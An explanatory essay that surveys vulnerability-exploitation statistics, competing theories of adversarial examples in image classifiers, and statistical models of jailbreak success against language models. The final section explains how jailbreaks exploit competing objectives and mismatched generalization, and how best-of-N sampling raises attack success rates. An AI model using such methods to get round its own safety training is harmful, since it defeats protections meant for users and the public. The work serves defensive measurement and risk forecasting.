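VulnCheck also keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Cornelißen reports that the list had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November, about 1.4% of the number published, and that VulnCheck considers this share stable.

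The share has changed a good deal over a longer period. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) puts it at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Between late 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of CVEs published rose by 45% and the number newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%, so the share must have been about 1.8% in late 2025. The share was easier to predict than the number of CVEs published, though not easy. A forecaster who assumed that it would stay at its late-2025 level would have been about a third too high, whereas the number of CVEs published is likely to be around twice FIRST's median forecast.

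The way VulnCheck calculates the share also makes its stability hard to interpret. It divides the number of vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited, whatever their age, by the number of CVEs published in the same period. About 30% of the vulnerabilities added to its list in the first half of 2026 were more than a year old. A sudden rise in publications will therefore lower the share at first, even if attackers eventually exploit the same proportion of new vulnerabilities as of old ones. An alternative is to measure the share of a single year's CVEs that attackers have exploited. For 2025, that share was about 1%, or 422 vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. That count can only grow as evidence of more attacks comes in.

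Forecasting exploitation properly would require some idea of why attackers use so few vulnerabilities. Perhaps they have limited time and need only a few ways in, in which case the number they exploit should stay about the same no matter how many are published. Or perhaps each new vulnerability has roughly the same chance of being useful to them, in which case the number they exploit should rise in proportion to the number published.

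Data from the first half of 2026 favour the view that attackers' limited time restricts how many vulnerabilities they exploit. They exploited roughly 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025, although far more were available. Later data favour the view that exploitation grows in proportion to the number of CVEs published. VulnCheck's list gained 495 entries in the first half of the year, or about 83 a month. If the November figure uses the same method, additions then rose to about 195 a month, roughly in step with publications.

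Other organisations' counts fall in between. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a shorter list of exploited vulnerabilities. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports that the agency had added 324 by 27 November, against 224 in 2025, a rise of 45%. Google's average rose about 71%, from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month between January and August 2026. These counts are much smaller than VulnCheck's, which suggests that they depend heavily on where each organisation looks and what it accepts as evidence. A constant share on one company's list is therefore weak support for a general rule.

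Vulnerabilities found with AI do not yet seem unusually dangerous. VulnCheck identified 1,061 credited to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. But with so few exploited, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 2.2%, and attackers may not have had time to use the newest ones.

Defenders may have more success predicting which vulnerabilities attackers will choose. Microsoft's Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact group of vulnerabilities. A third of the additions to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites.

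In June CISA told federal agencies to set deadlines for fixing a flaw by asking whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Speed matters more now because the median time between a vulnerability's publication and the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

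## Theories of why adversarial examples exist

Researchers have not agreed on what causes adversarial examples. They have proposed at least five explanations since 2014, and several may be true at once. Computer scientists do know what causes memory-safety bugs, which is why the compiler for a memory-safe language can rule out that whole class of bugs.

Image classifiers are the best place to compare these explanations because attacks on them are easy to define exactly. The most popular test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. A network receives each photograph as 3,072 numbers, the red, green and blue values of 32 × 32 pixels. The attacker may change each number by at most 8/255 of its range. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. An ordinary network can classify 95% of unaltered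 CIFAR-10 images correctly and still have a robust accuracy of 0%.

Each explanation implies a different remedy:

| Explanation | What should make a network more robust |
|---|---|
| Networks behave too linearly | Less linear components |
| In many dimensions, errors lie close to everything | Fewer errors on ordinary images |
| Images contain useful but brittle patterns | Training data without those patterns |
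| Networks are too small | More parameters |
| Networks pack too many features together | More room for each feature |

### Linearity

Early guesses about the cause blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker changes every input by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the average size of a weight is m, the total rises by

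ε × m × n.

Suppose that every weight has a size of 0.1 and the attacker changes each input by 0.01. Each change moves the total by 0.001, so 3,072 of them together move it by about 3. In a larger photograph with 150,528 numbers, they would move it by about 150. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by less than 0.1 in the small photograph and about 0.4 in the large one.

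A formula in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) implies that the smallest successful attack on a linear classifier changes each input by slightly more than the total divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. If a small photograph in the example has a total of 2, a change of about 0.0065 per input is enough.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly because designers choose components that make them easy to train. If so, a single step that takes little computation should fool them. The attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by the same amount in that direction. On images of handwritten digits, changes of a quarter of the pixel range produced an error rate of 99.9% in a shallow classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network.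 Training a network similar to the deeper one on such examples cut its error rate on them to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, which would be expected if random changes cancel out.

Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted". The explanation's central assumption is that a network is linear around an image, which implies that the image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network bends more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

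The prediction was still right, since the one-step attack works. A function can bend many times and still increase steadily, so a weaker version of the explanation may hold, in which networks are steep in certain directions, though this doesn't explain why they are steep.

### High-dimensional geometry

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, asked whether any model that makes a few mistakes must have mistakes close to almost every input. They trained networks on an artificial task, classifying points in 500 dimensions by whether they lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. A deliberate search still found misclassified points on the inner sphere, at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random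 starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

On a sphere with many dimensions, almost all of the surface lies close to the equator, whichever point you choose as the pole. Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of the sphere. These errors are furthest from everything else if they form a cap around one pole, but in 500 dimensions even this cap stretches almost to the equator. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

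Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and p is the model's accuracy. Φ⁻¹(p) describes a position on a bell curve: it is the number of standard deviations above the average that leaves a share p of the curve below. For an accuracy of 99% it is 2.33, so the distance is at most 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. To double that distance, a model would have to cut its errors from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

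The limit holds for every model, so on this task a new design can help only if it also reduces ordinary errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three designs on varying amounts of data, and all came close to the limit. One design that suited the task especially well learned it perfectly from unlimited data and then had no adversarial examples.

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Similar arguments work for any data that is "concentrated", which roughly means that almost every input is close to some member of any sizeable group of inputs. In 2019, Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues measured concentration in real image datasets and found less than the explanation requires.

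Figures from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, support the same conclusion. Its ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 5.2% of unaltered images and has a robust accuracy of 0%. The most robust model on the leaderboard misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images but has a robust accuracy of 73.7%. If ordinary networks were already at a limit set by their error rate, a model with more errors could not be so much more robust.

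Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, proposed a different geometric explanation, which depends on what a network has learned. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To estimate how many dimensions this set has, they collected samples and measured the variance λ along each direction in which the samples differ. The effective number of dimensions is

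(sum of the λ)² / (sum of the λ²).

This measure is 1 if the samples all lie along a line and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10. For the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class, it was about 3,060, and most of the samples looked like random noise. CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, accepted sets of images with as many dimensions for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

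A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image. In a simplified model, Salvatore and colleagues calculated that the squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. They therefore predicted that more robust networks would have sets that have fewer dimensions and lie farther from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 networks. Even the most robust networks had sets with about 250 dimensions, far more than real photographs have.

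However, the sampling method could produce this pattern even if the theory is wrong. Salvatore and colleagues started each sample from random noise and altered it until the network was confident. A tiny alteration is enough for a fragile network, so its samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. High dimension may therefore be a result of fragility rather than its cause. None of the 18 networks had been trained to have lower-dimensional sets, so a better test would be to train networks that way and see whether they become more robust.

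### Brittle patterns and transfer between models

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the data rather than to the networks. They proposed that some patterns in images help predict the correct label, even though tiny changes can erase or reverse them. People do not notice these patterns, but training rewards a network for using anything that improves its accuracy.

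The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" altered training images so that a network misclassified each one, then used the wrong answer as the image's training label. For example, a picture of a dog might be altered imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a cat, and then be labelled "cat". The labels would look wrong to a person, yet a new network trained on these images learned to classify unaltered images correctly. The invisible changes must therefore have contained real information that a network can use to recognise cats.

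The theory also accounts for transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model fools another. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that transfer is hard to explain if adversarial examples are bugs, because separately written programs seldom have the same bug. If the brittle patterns are in the data, though, different models can learn the same ones. Transfer is common but does not always occur. Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made for an adversarially trained network fooled an ordinary one 40.9% of the time, whereas examples made for the ordinary network fooled it 89.4% of the time.

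*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) objects that some adversarial examples may not involve adding or removing brittle patterns, so bugs could exist alongside features. The theory also gives no way to calculate a network's robustness from a description of its training data.

### Too little capacity

Adversarial examples may exist because networks are too small. A network with few parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) may be able to fit its training data only with a function that changes abruptly from one image to the next. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke turned this idea into a mathematical law that relates a network's number of parameters to its smoothness, meaning how little its output changes when someone alters the input slightly.

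Larger models tend to be more robust. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that making a model ten times larger reduced attackers' success by about 13.4% on average, while using ten times as much training data reduced it by only 3.2%.

But size can't explain why ordinary networks fail so completely. The ordinary network on RobustBench uses the WideResNet-28-10 design. Another entry with the same design, and so essentially the same number of parameters, reaches a robust accuracy of 67.7% after adversarial training. A small network may limit how much adversarial training can achieve, but the ordinary network was large enough to be far more robust than it was.

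Some designs also need fewer parameters than others to reach similar robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, with about a third as many parameters as a leading WideResNet. Its robust accuracy was slightly higher, at 71.3% compared with 70.7%.

### Superposition

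The newest explanation comes from research on how networks store information. A feature is a property that a network represents, such as "has fur", and researchers usually picture it as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. Networks appear to store many more than n features by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates the features that overlap with it.

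Ordinary images activate few features at a time, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can deliberately make it add up. If the feature "cat" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other features, raising each of those features by 0.1 raises "cat" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as if a cat were in the picture. This argument is similar to Goodfellow's, but it also gives a reason why networks are sensitive in some directions and not in others.

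Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether packing features tightly makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They varied how often the features occurred, because networks pack features more tightly when each one is rare. Networks with tighter packing were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when features sat in opposite pairs. Making networks more robust through adversarial training also led them to pack their features less tightly.

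Nobody can yet directly measure or adjust the superposition in a large network, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure for ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's internal activity from a small number of features. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. Images altered by a strong attack also activated 2.8 times as many features in the network's last stage as unaltered images did. But these results do not show that reducing superposition would make a real network more robust.

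Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tried to predict the attacks themselves. In their toy task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. They could therefore recalculate the right answer after any attack, and count the attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the right answer. The network had to pass the evidence for k classes through m dimensions, where m is smaller than k.

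The network is linear, so the best attack follows from its weights. Let W be the table of weights that compresses the input, and let a and b be the directions that the network uses to read off classes A and B. The network's preference for B over A is (b − a) · Wx, where x is the input. The small change that raises this preference most points in the direction

Wᵀ(b − a),

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Stevinson and colleagues compared this direction with the changes that a standard attack program found. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the match was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored 0.

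This is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. The formula is the gradient of the preference for B over A, and the attack program also follows a gradient, so they would agree in any linear network. Two other results are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. When Stevinson and colleagues kept the number of dimensions, m, fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes.

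They also predicted when attacks would transfer. If evidence for different classes tends to appear together in the training data, networks should learn similar arrangements of features, so an attack on one network should work on another. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the evidence was unrelated, 33% when it came in linked pairs, and 98% when it was linked across all classes. The 5% rate is hard to explain with brittle patterns alone, because those networks had learned the same task from the same kind of data.

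Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on real images, with a similar bottleneck just before the final answer. An attack that makes the network label a truck as a car also changes its scores for horse, ship and the other classes, and the theory predicts the pattern of these changes from the final layer's weights. The table shows the correlation between prediction and measurement on CIFAR-10, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

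| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Correlation | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The superposition theory works best on networks too constrained to be useful. A correlation of 0.16 explains less than 3% of the variation, yet attacks still succeeded against the networks with that correlation. In networks without a bottleneck, the correlation rose from 0.14 with the weakest weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small, to 0.79 with the strongest. Interference in earlier layers might account for the other attacks, but nobody has a reliable list of the features stored there. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, and they expect the main cause to vary between models.

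### Randomized smoothing

A defender can get a guarantee without knowing which explanation is right. Randomized smoothing is a certified defence that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies the noisy copies, and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

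Suppose a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, get the answer "cat". An attacker who moves the image a certain distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary directly across the attacker's path, with "cat" on one side and another answer on the other. Since a share p of the cloud is on the "cat" side, the boundary must be Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. The majority changes only when the centre reaches the boundary, so the answer is safe against any change shorter than

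R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

If σ is half the range of a pixel and 99% of the copies are classified as "cat", R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. R is a straight-line distance in 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image. Changing every number by the same amount moves the image about 55 times that amount, so the guarantee covers changes of up to about 5/255 per number, less than the 8/255 in the standard test. For a photograph with 150,528 numbers, the same R covers changes of less than 1/255 per number, and 1/255 is the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

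More noise gives a larger σ but makes the images harder to recognise. The defender estimates p from a sample, so more copies also help, though slowly. If all 1,000 copies get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives an R of about 1.23. Using 100,000 copies raises R only to about 1.9.

Even so, the formula is a security law in Schneider's sense. It covers every attack shorter than R, including ones nobody has invented, and it applies to any underlying classifier. It guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so if the original answer was wrong, it may already serve the attacker.

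Other certified defences analyse the network directly instead of adding noise. For one such model, RobustBench lists a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, while the strongest known attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%. The model's true robust accuracy therefore lies between these two close figures, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### Forecasting robustness from scale

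Researchers can also forecast robust accuracy by extrapolating from experiments. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted a formula for the network's loss, a measure of error that combines its performance on ordinary and attacked images. With perfect artificial images, the formula is

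loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. Larger networks shrink the first term and more data shrinks the second, but nothing reduces E. For imperfect images, Bartoldson and colleagues made B and E depend on image quality. The formula predicted the loss accurately for two sets of artificial images that they had left out when fitting it.

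The formula also implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computing used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters using the same amount of computing, and its robust accuracy was about one percentage point higher. With more computing, they set a record robust accuracy of 73.71%.

They also forecast that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, regardless of computing power. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. That is hundreds of millions of times more computation than their record run used, so a small error in the fitted curve could change the estimate greatly.

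To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test was 90.46%, close to the forecast ceiling. Using their answers and GPT-4's, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had removed the original object or made it look like something else. Without these images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

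The two figures near 90% may agree partly by coincidence. Three researchers are a small sample, and they saw images designed to fool one particular network. The attack would produce different images against a more robust network, and more of them might be invalid. Still, the study found a flaw in the test, since a perfect classifier should not give the original label to a picture that no longer shows the original object.

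The table shows the best robust accuracy published by each year, using RobustBench's figures up to 2024 and Wu and colleagues' result for 2025.

| Year | Best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |
| 2025 | 75.0% |

Bartoldson and colleagues' model is still first on the leaderboard. A later entry, MeanSparse, added a component to that model and scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks. A stronger attack cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the model without the component. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28%. Wu and colleagues also trained a larger vision transformer for much longer, and it reached 74.97%. That model is not on the leaderboard and has been tested only with AutoAttack, so its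 score could fall too, although it has no added component of the kind that made MeanSparse look more robust than it was.

The forecast has held so far, since progress has been slow and nobody has come near 90%. But this is a weak test, because few people seem to be trying. Bunzel counted 98 robust models on this leaderboard, none published after 2024. The forecast also assumes that training methods stay much the same, and Bartoldson and colleagues called for better ones. A new method that reached 85% with an ordinary amount of compute would refute their estimate of the compute required, and a score well above 90% on the original test would refute the ceiling.

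## Statistical laws of jailbreak success

Explanations of jailbreaks, unlike those of adversarial examples, focus on safety training, in which a developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* that this training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers also train a model to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions. An attacker can write an input for which a refusal would conflict with both. Mismatched generalization arises because a model learns from a much wider range of text than safety training covers. The model therefore has abilities that safety training did not address, and an attacker who uses one of them may get an answer to a request that the model would refuse if it were made plainly.

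Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design new attacks, which they tried on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests adapted from the companies' own safety tests and on more than 96% of the full set, which included 317 requests that the team did not look at until they had collected their data. When the team reversed the part of one attack that was supposed to create the conflict, GPT-4 gave no harmful output on any request in the set.

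This account implied that larger size alone would not make models safer, because competing objectives come from what training rewards, and a larger model may gain even more abilities that safety training misses. It also implied that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and cryptographers have since proved versions of this claim for filters. But a developer could not use the account to predict whether a new model would fail on 1% or 90% of harmful requests, or how many attempts an attacker would need. It is also hard to refute, because people can usually fit a successful jailbreak under one of its two headings afterwards.

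### From one attempt to many

Researchers have predicted actual numbers by treating an attack as a series of random attempts. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 99 times and answer it the next time. An attacker can also vary the input at random. As with fuzzing, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

where p is the chance of success on each attempt. With p at 5%, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is less than 1%.

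In 2024 John Hughes and colleagues measured the average success rate over many harmful requests and found that it rose much more slowly than the formula above predicts. The failure rate roughly followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divided it by about the same number. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the same data one request at a time and found that every request did follow the formula. The average behaves differently because some requests are far harder than others. The easy ones succeed early, and after that the average depends on the few that almost never succeed.

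Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the distribution of the requests' success chances also follows one close to zero. This explained why attacks on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, were an exception in the data and succeeded faster than any power law. Every request to that model had succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no extremely hard ones to slow the average down.

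Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a formula for the average with only two adjustable numbers, a and b. They assumed that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The height of the curve at p is

pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b).

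B(a, b) is the area under the curve pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ between p = 0 and p = 1, and dividing by it makes the total probability equal 1.

1. A request with success chance p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ.
2. To average this over all requests, multiply it by the height of the curve and find the area under the result. The multiplication only changes the power of (1 − p), from b − 1 to b + N − 1.
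3. By the definition of B, the new area is B(a, b + N) / B(a, b). This is the average failure rate.

The attack success rate after N attempts is therefore

ASR(N) = 1 − B(a, b + N) / B(a, b).

Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 10. The average chance of success on one attempt is a/(a + b), or about 5%. The table compares this case with one where every request has that same chance.

| Attempts per request | Chances vary between requests | Every request has the same chance |
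|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 30% | 39% |
| 100 | 70% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 97% | over 99.9% |

When N is large, the failure rate is roughly proportional to N⁻ᵃ, which is a power law. With a at 0.5, ten times as many attempts divide the failure rate by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. A larger a makes success climb faster. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formulas are right.)

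### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

To test the formula, Feng and colleagues used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They combined three kinds of attack with two target models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and two automated judges of whether an attack had worked. For each of the 12 combinations they made 100 attempts per request, estimated a from the results, and scaled up the failure rate they had observed:

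failure rate at 1,000 = failure rate at 100 × (100/1,000)ᵃ.

In the worked example, this turns a failure rate of 29.8% into 9.4%, close to the exact answer of 9.8%.

The forecasts missed the true success rate at 1,000 attempts by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The baseline assumed that each request's true success rate equaled its observed rate, so it predicted that any request that failed in all 100 attempts would never succeed. In the combination where the Beta forecast was least accurate, it was 82.5%, the baseline forecast was 67.0%, and the true rate was 88.6%.

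That baseline is easy to beat. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) had already used a Beta distribution for this purpose and compared it with stronger alternatives, including the common method of fitting a straight line to the data on logarithmic scales. The points on such a line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and a trend that dominates the first hundred attempts may fade later. The Beta method matched the true results far more closely. The paper also recommends spending most of the test budget on requests that have not yet succeeded, because whether a request succeeds 25% or 75% of the time makes no difference to an attacker with 100 attempts, while the difference between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 matters a great deal.

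The formula can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts for three combinations. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Because each attempt costs money, this comes close to how cryptographers forecast the cost of an attack.

Ranking attacks by their success on a single attempt may lead to the wrong choice. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack succeeded less often than another at first but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also reports that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

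The values of a and b apply to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. If any of these changes, a forecaster has to measure them again. Changing the judge alone can shift the measured success rate by more than the error in the forecast. One attack on Llama-3.1-8B reached 97.6% after 1,000 attempts according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other.

Repetition also makes a judge's mistakes add up. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one false success for 63% of requests, even if the model never says anything harmful. In an experiment that repeated unchanged requests, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found a success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases and 50% when a language model graded the answers. An informal manual review found a rate of 42%.

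### Is it really a power law?

The exact shape of the curve makes little difference between 100 and 1,000 attempts, but it could make a large one for a company that handles billions of messages. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only approximate. The argument uses a model from physics in which a particle occasionally escapes from a trap by getting over a barrier. For a given random variation of a request, the probability of a harmful output is

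p = e^(−α − η/T),

up to a maximum of 1. Here α is a barrier that belongs to the request, η is an extra barrier that differs from one variation to the next, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. If α is 2, η is 1 and T is 1, p is e⁻³, or about 5%. Doubling the temperature halves the effect of η only, which raises p to about 8%.

Within each request, low values of η are common and high values are rare. Five numbers describe a language model's resistance: the average and spread of α across requests, the average and spread of a quantity that sets how high η tends to be, and the correlation between α and that quantity. Biroli estimated these numbers for five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. One had no safety training, and about half of its outputs on a typical variation counted as harmful.

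Biroli then tested a forecast on two of the five language models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family. The barrier model, fitted to 100 variations of each request, predicted the share of requests that would survive 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model was off by a factor of about 1.7 for one Qwen model and almost 2 for the other.

This is good evidence about the shape of the curve but poor evidence that the method saves effort, because Biroli collected 30,000 outputs per request (300 for each of the 100 variations), three times the 10,000 in the test. The main judge was also unreliable. When people checked a sample of the outputs it had flagged for one of the Qwen models, they considered only 14% harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The barrier model still beat the Beta model when Biroli repeated the forecasts with the stricter judge, and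 again when counting only outputs that both judges flagged.

The two models differ in how many extremely hard requests they allow. In the barrier model, the logarithm of a request's success chance roughly follows a bell curve, so very small chances are rarer than in a Beta distribution. The exponent of the supposed power law therefore keeps rising as the number of variations grows. In Biroli's data, it rose from 0.1 at two variations to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 variations. In the Beta example above, it would also rise at first but level off at 0.5. If Biroli is right, a developer who extends a power law from early attempts will underestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

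The barrier model also predicts what happens when someone changes part of the system, which is what Spring and colleagues wanted from a mechanism. Using values fitted at one temperature, Biroli predicted success rates at four others, with errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a version in which temperature affected both barriers. Biroli could also estimate η fairly well from the language model's internal activity before it produced any output.

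Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, had proposed a different departure from the power law. They found that under a strong attack the failure rate after k attempts behaves like

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk),

where C, ν and μ are constants. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. But an attack may be strong enough to give even the safest request some minimum chance of success. If that minimum is one in 1,000, μ is about 0.001. The last factor then makes little difference after 100 attempts, but it cuts the failure rate to about a third of the power law's value after 1,000 and to almost nothing after 10,000. Halder and colleagues saw the curve bend this way for Llama-3.2-3B, while a stronger OpenAI model kept to the power law under attack.

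Biroli replies that the bend may come from using a limited number of test requests. Once attacks have succeeded on all but the hardest request, the failure rate depends only on that request, and the failure rate for a single request always falls exponentially. When Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests, the bend appeared later in larger subsets, as this explanation implies. If Halder and colleagues are right, the bend should stop moving once the set is large enough. Both could be right about different attacks, because Biroli used random variations while Halder and colleagues used inputs designed to be harmful. Repeating their experiment with several thousand requests would help settle the question.

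These curves all assume that each attempt is a new random draw, but researchers can violate that assumption by mistake. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one of their own experiments had repeated the same attempt 100 times for each request, because they had used identical input each time and set the model's temperature to zero. They raised the temperature and reran everything.

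### Rare behaviour in large deployments

The Beta and barrier models describe an attacker who keeps retrying a fixed list of requests. A developer may also want to know whether any of the many different messages users will send could produce a particular harmful output. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this from the most dangerous messages in a small test.

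They estimated the probability p that each test message would produce the output, even when p was tiny, and studied how the highest p grows with the number of messages. Based on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest members of a sample, they expected −ln p for the message with the highest p to shrink by the same proportion each time the number of messages increases tenfold.

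Suppose the highest p is one in a million among 100 messages and one in 10,000 among 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third each time the number of messages grows tenfold, the highest p will be about one in 460 among 10,000 messages and one in 60 among 100,000. A developer could therefore predict a problem that never occurred during testing.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 messages to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across a wider range of tests, some starting from only 100 messages, the figure was 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since it can separate a risk of 1% from one of 10%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false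 confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

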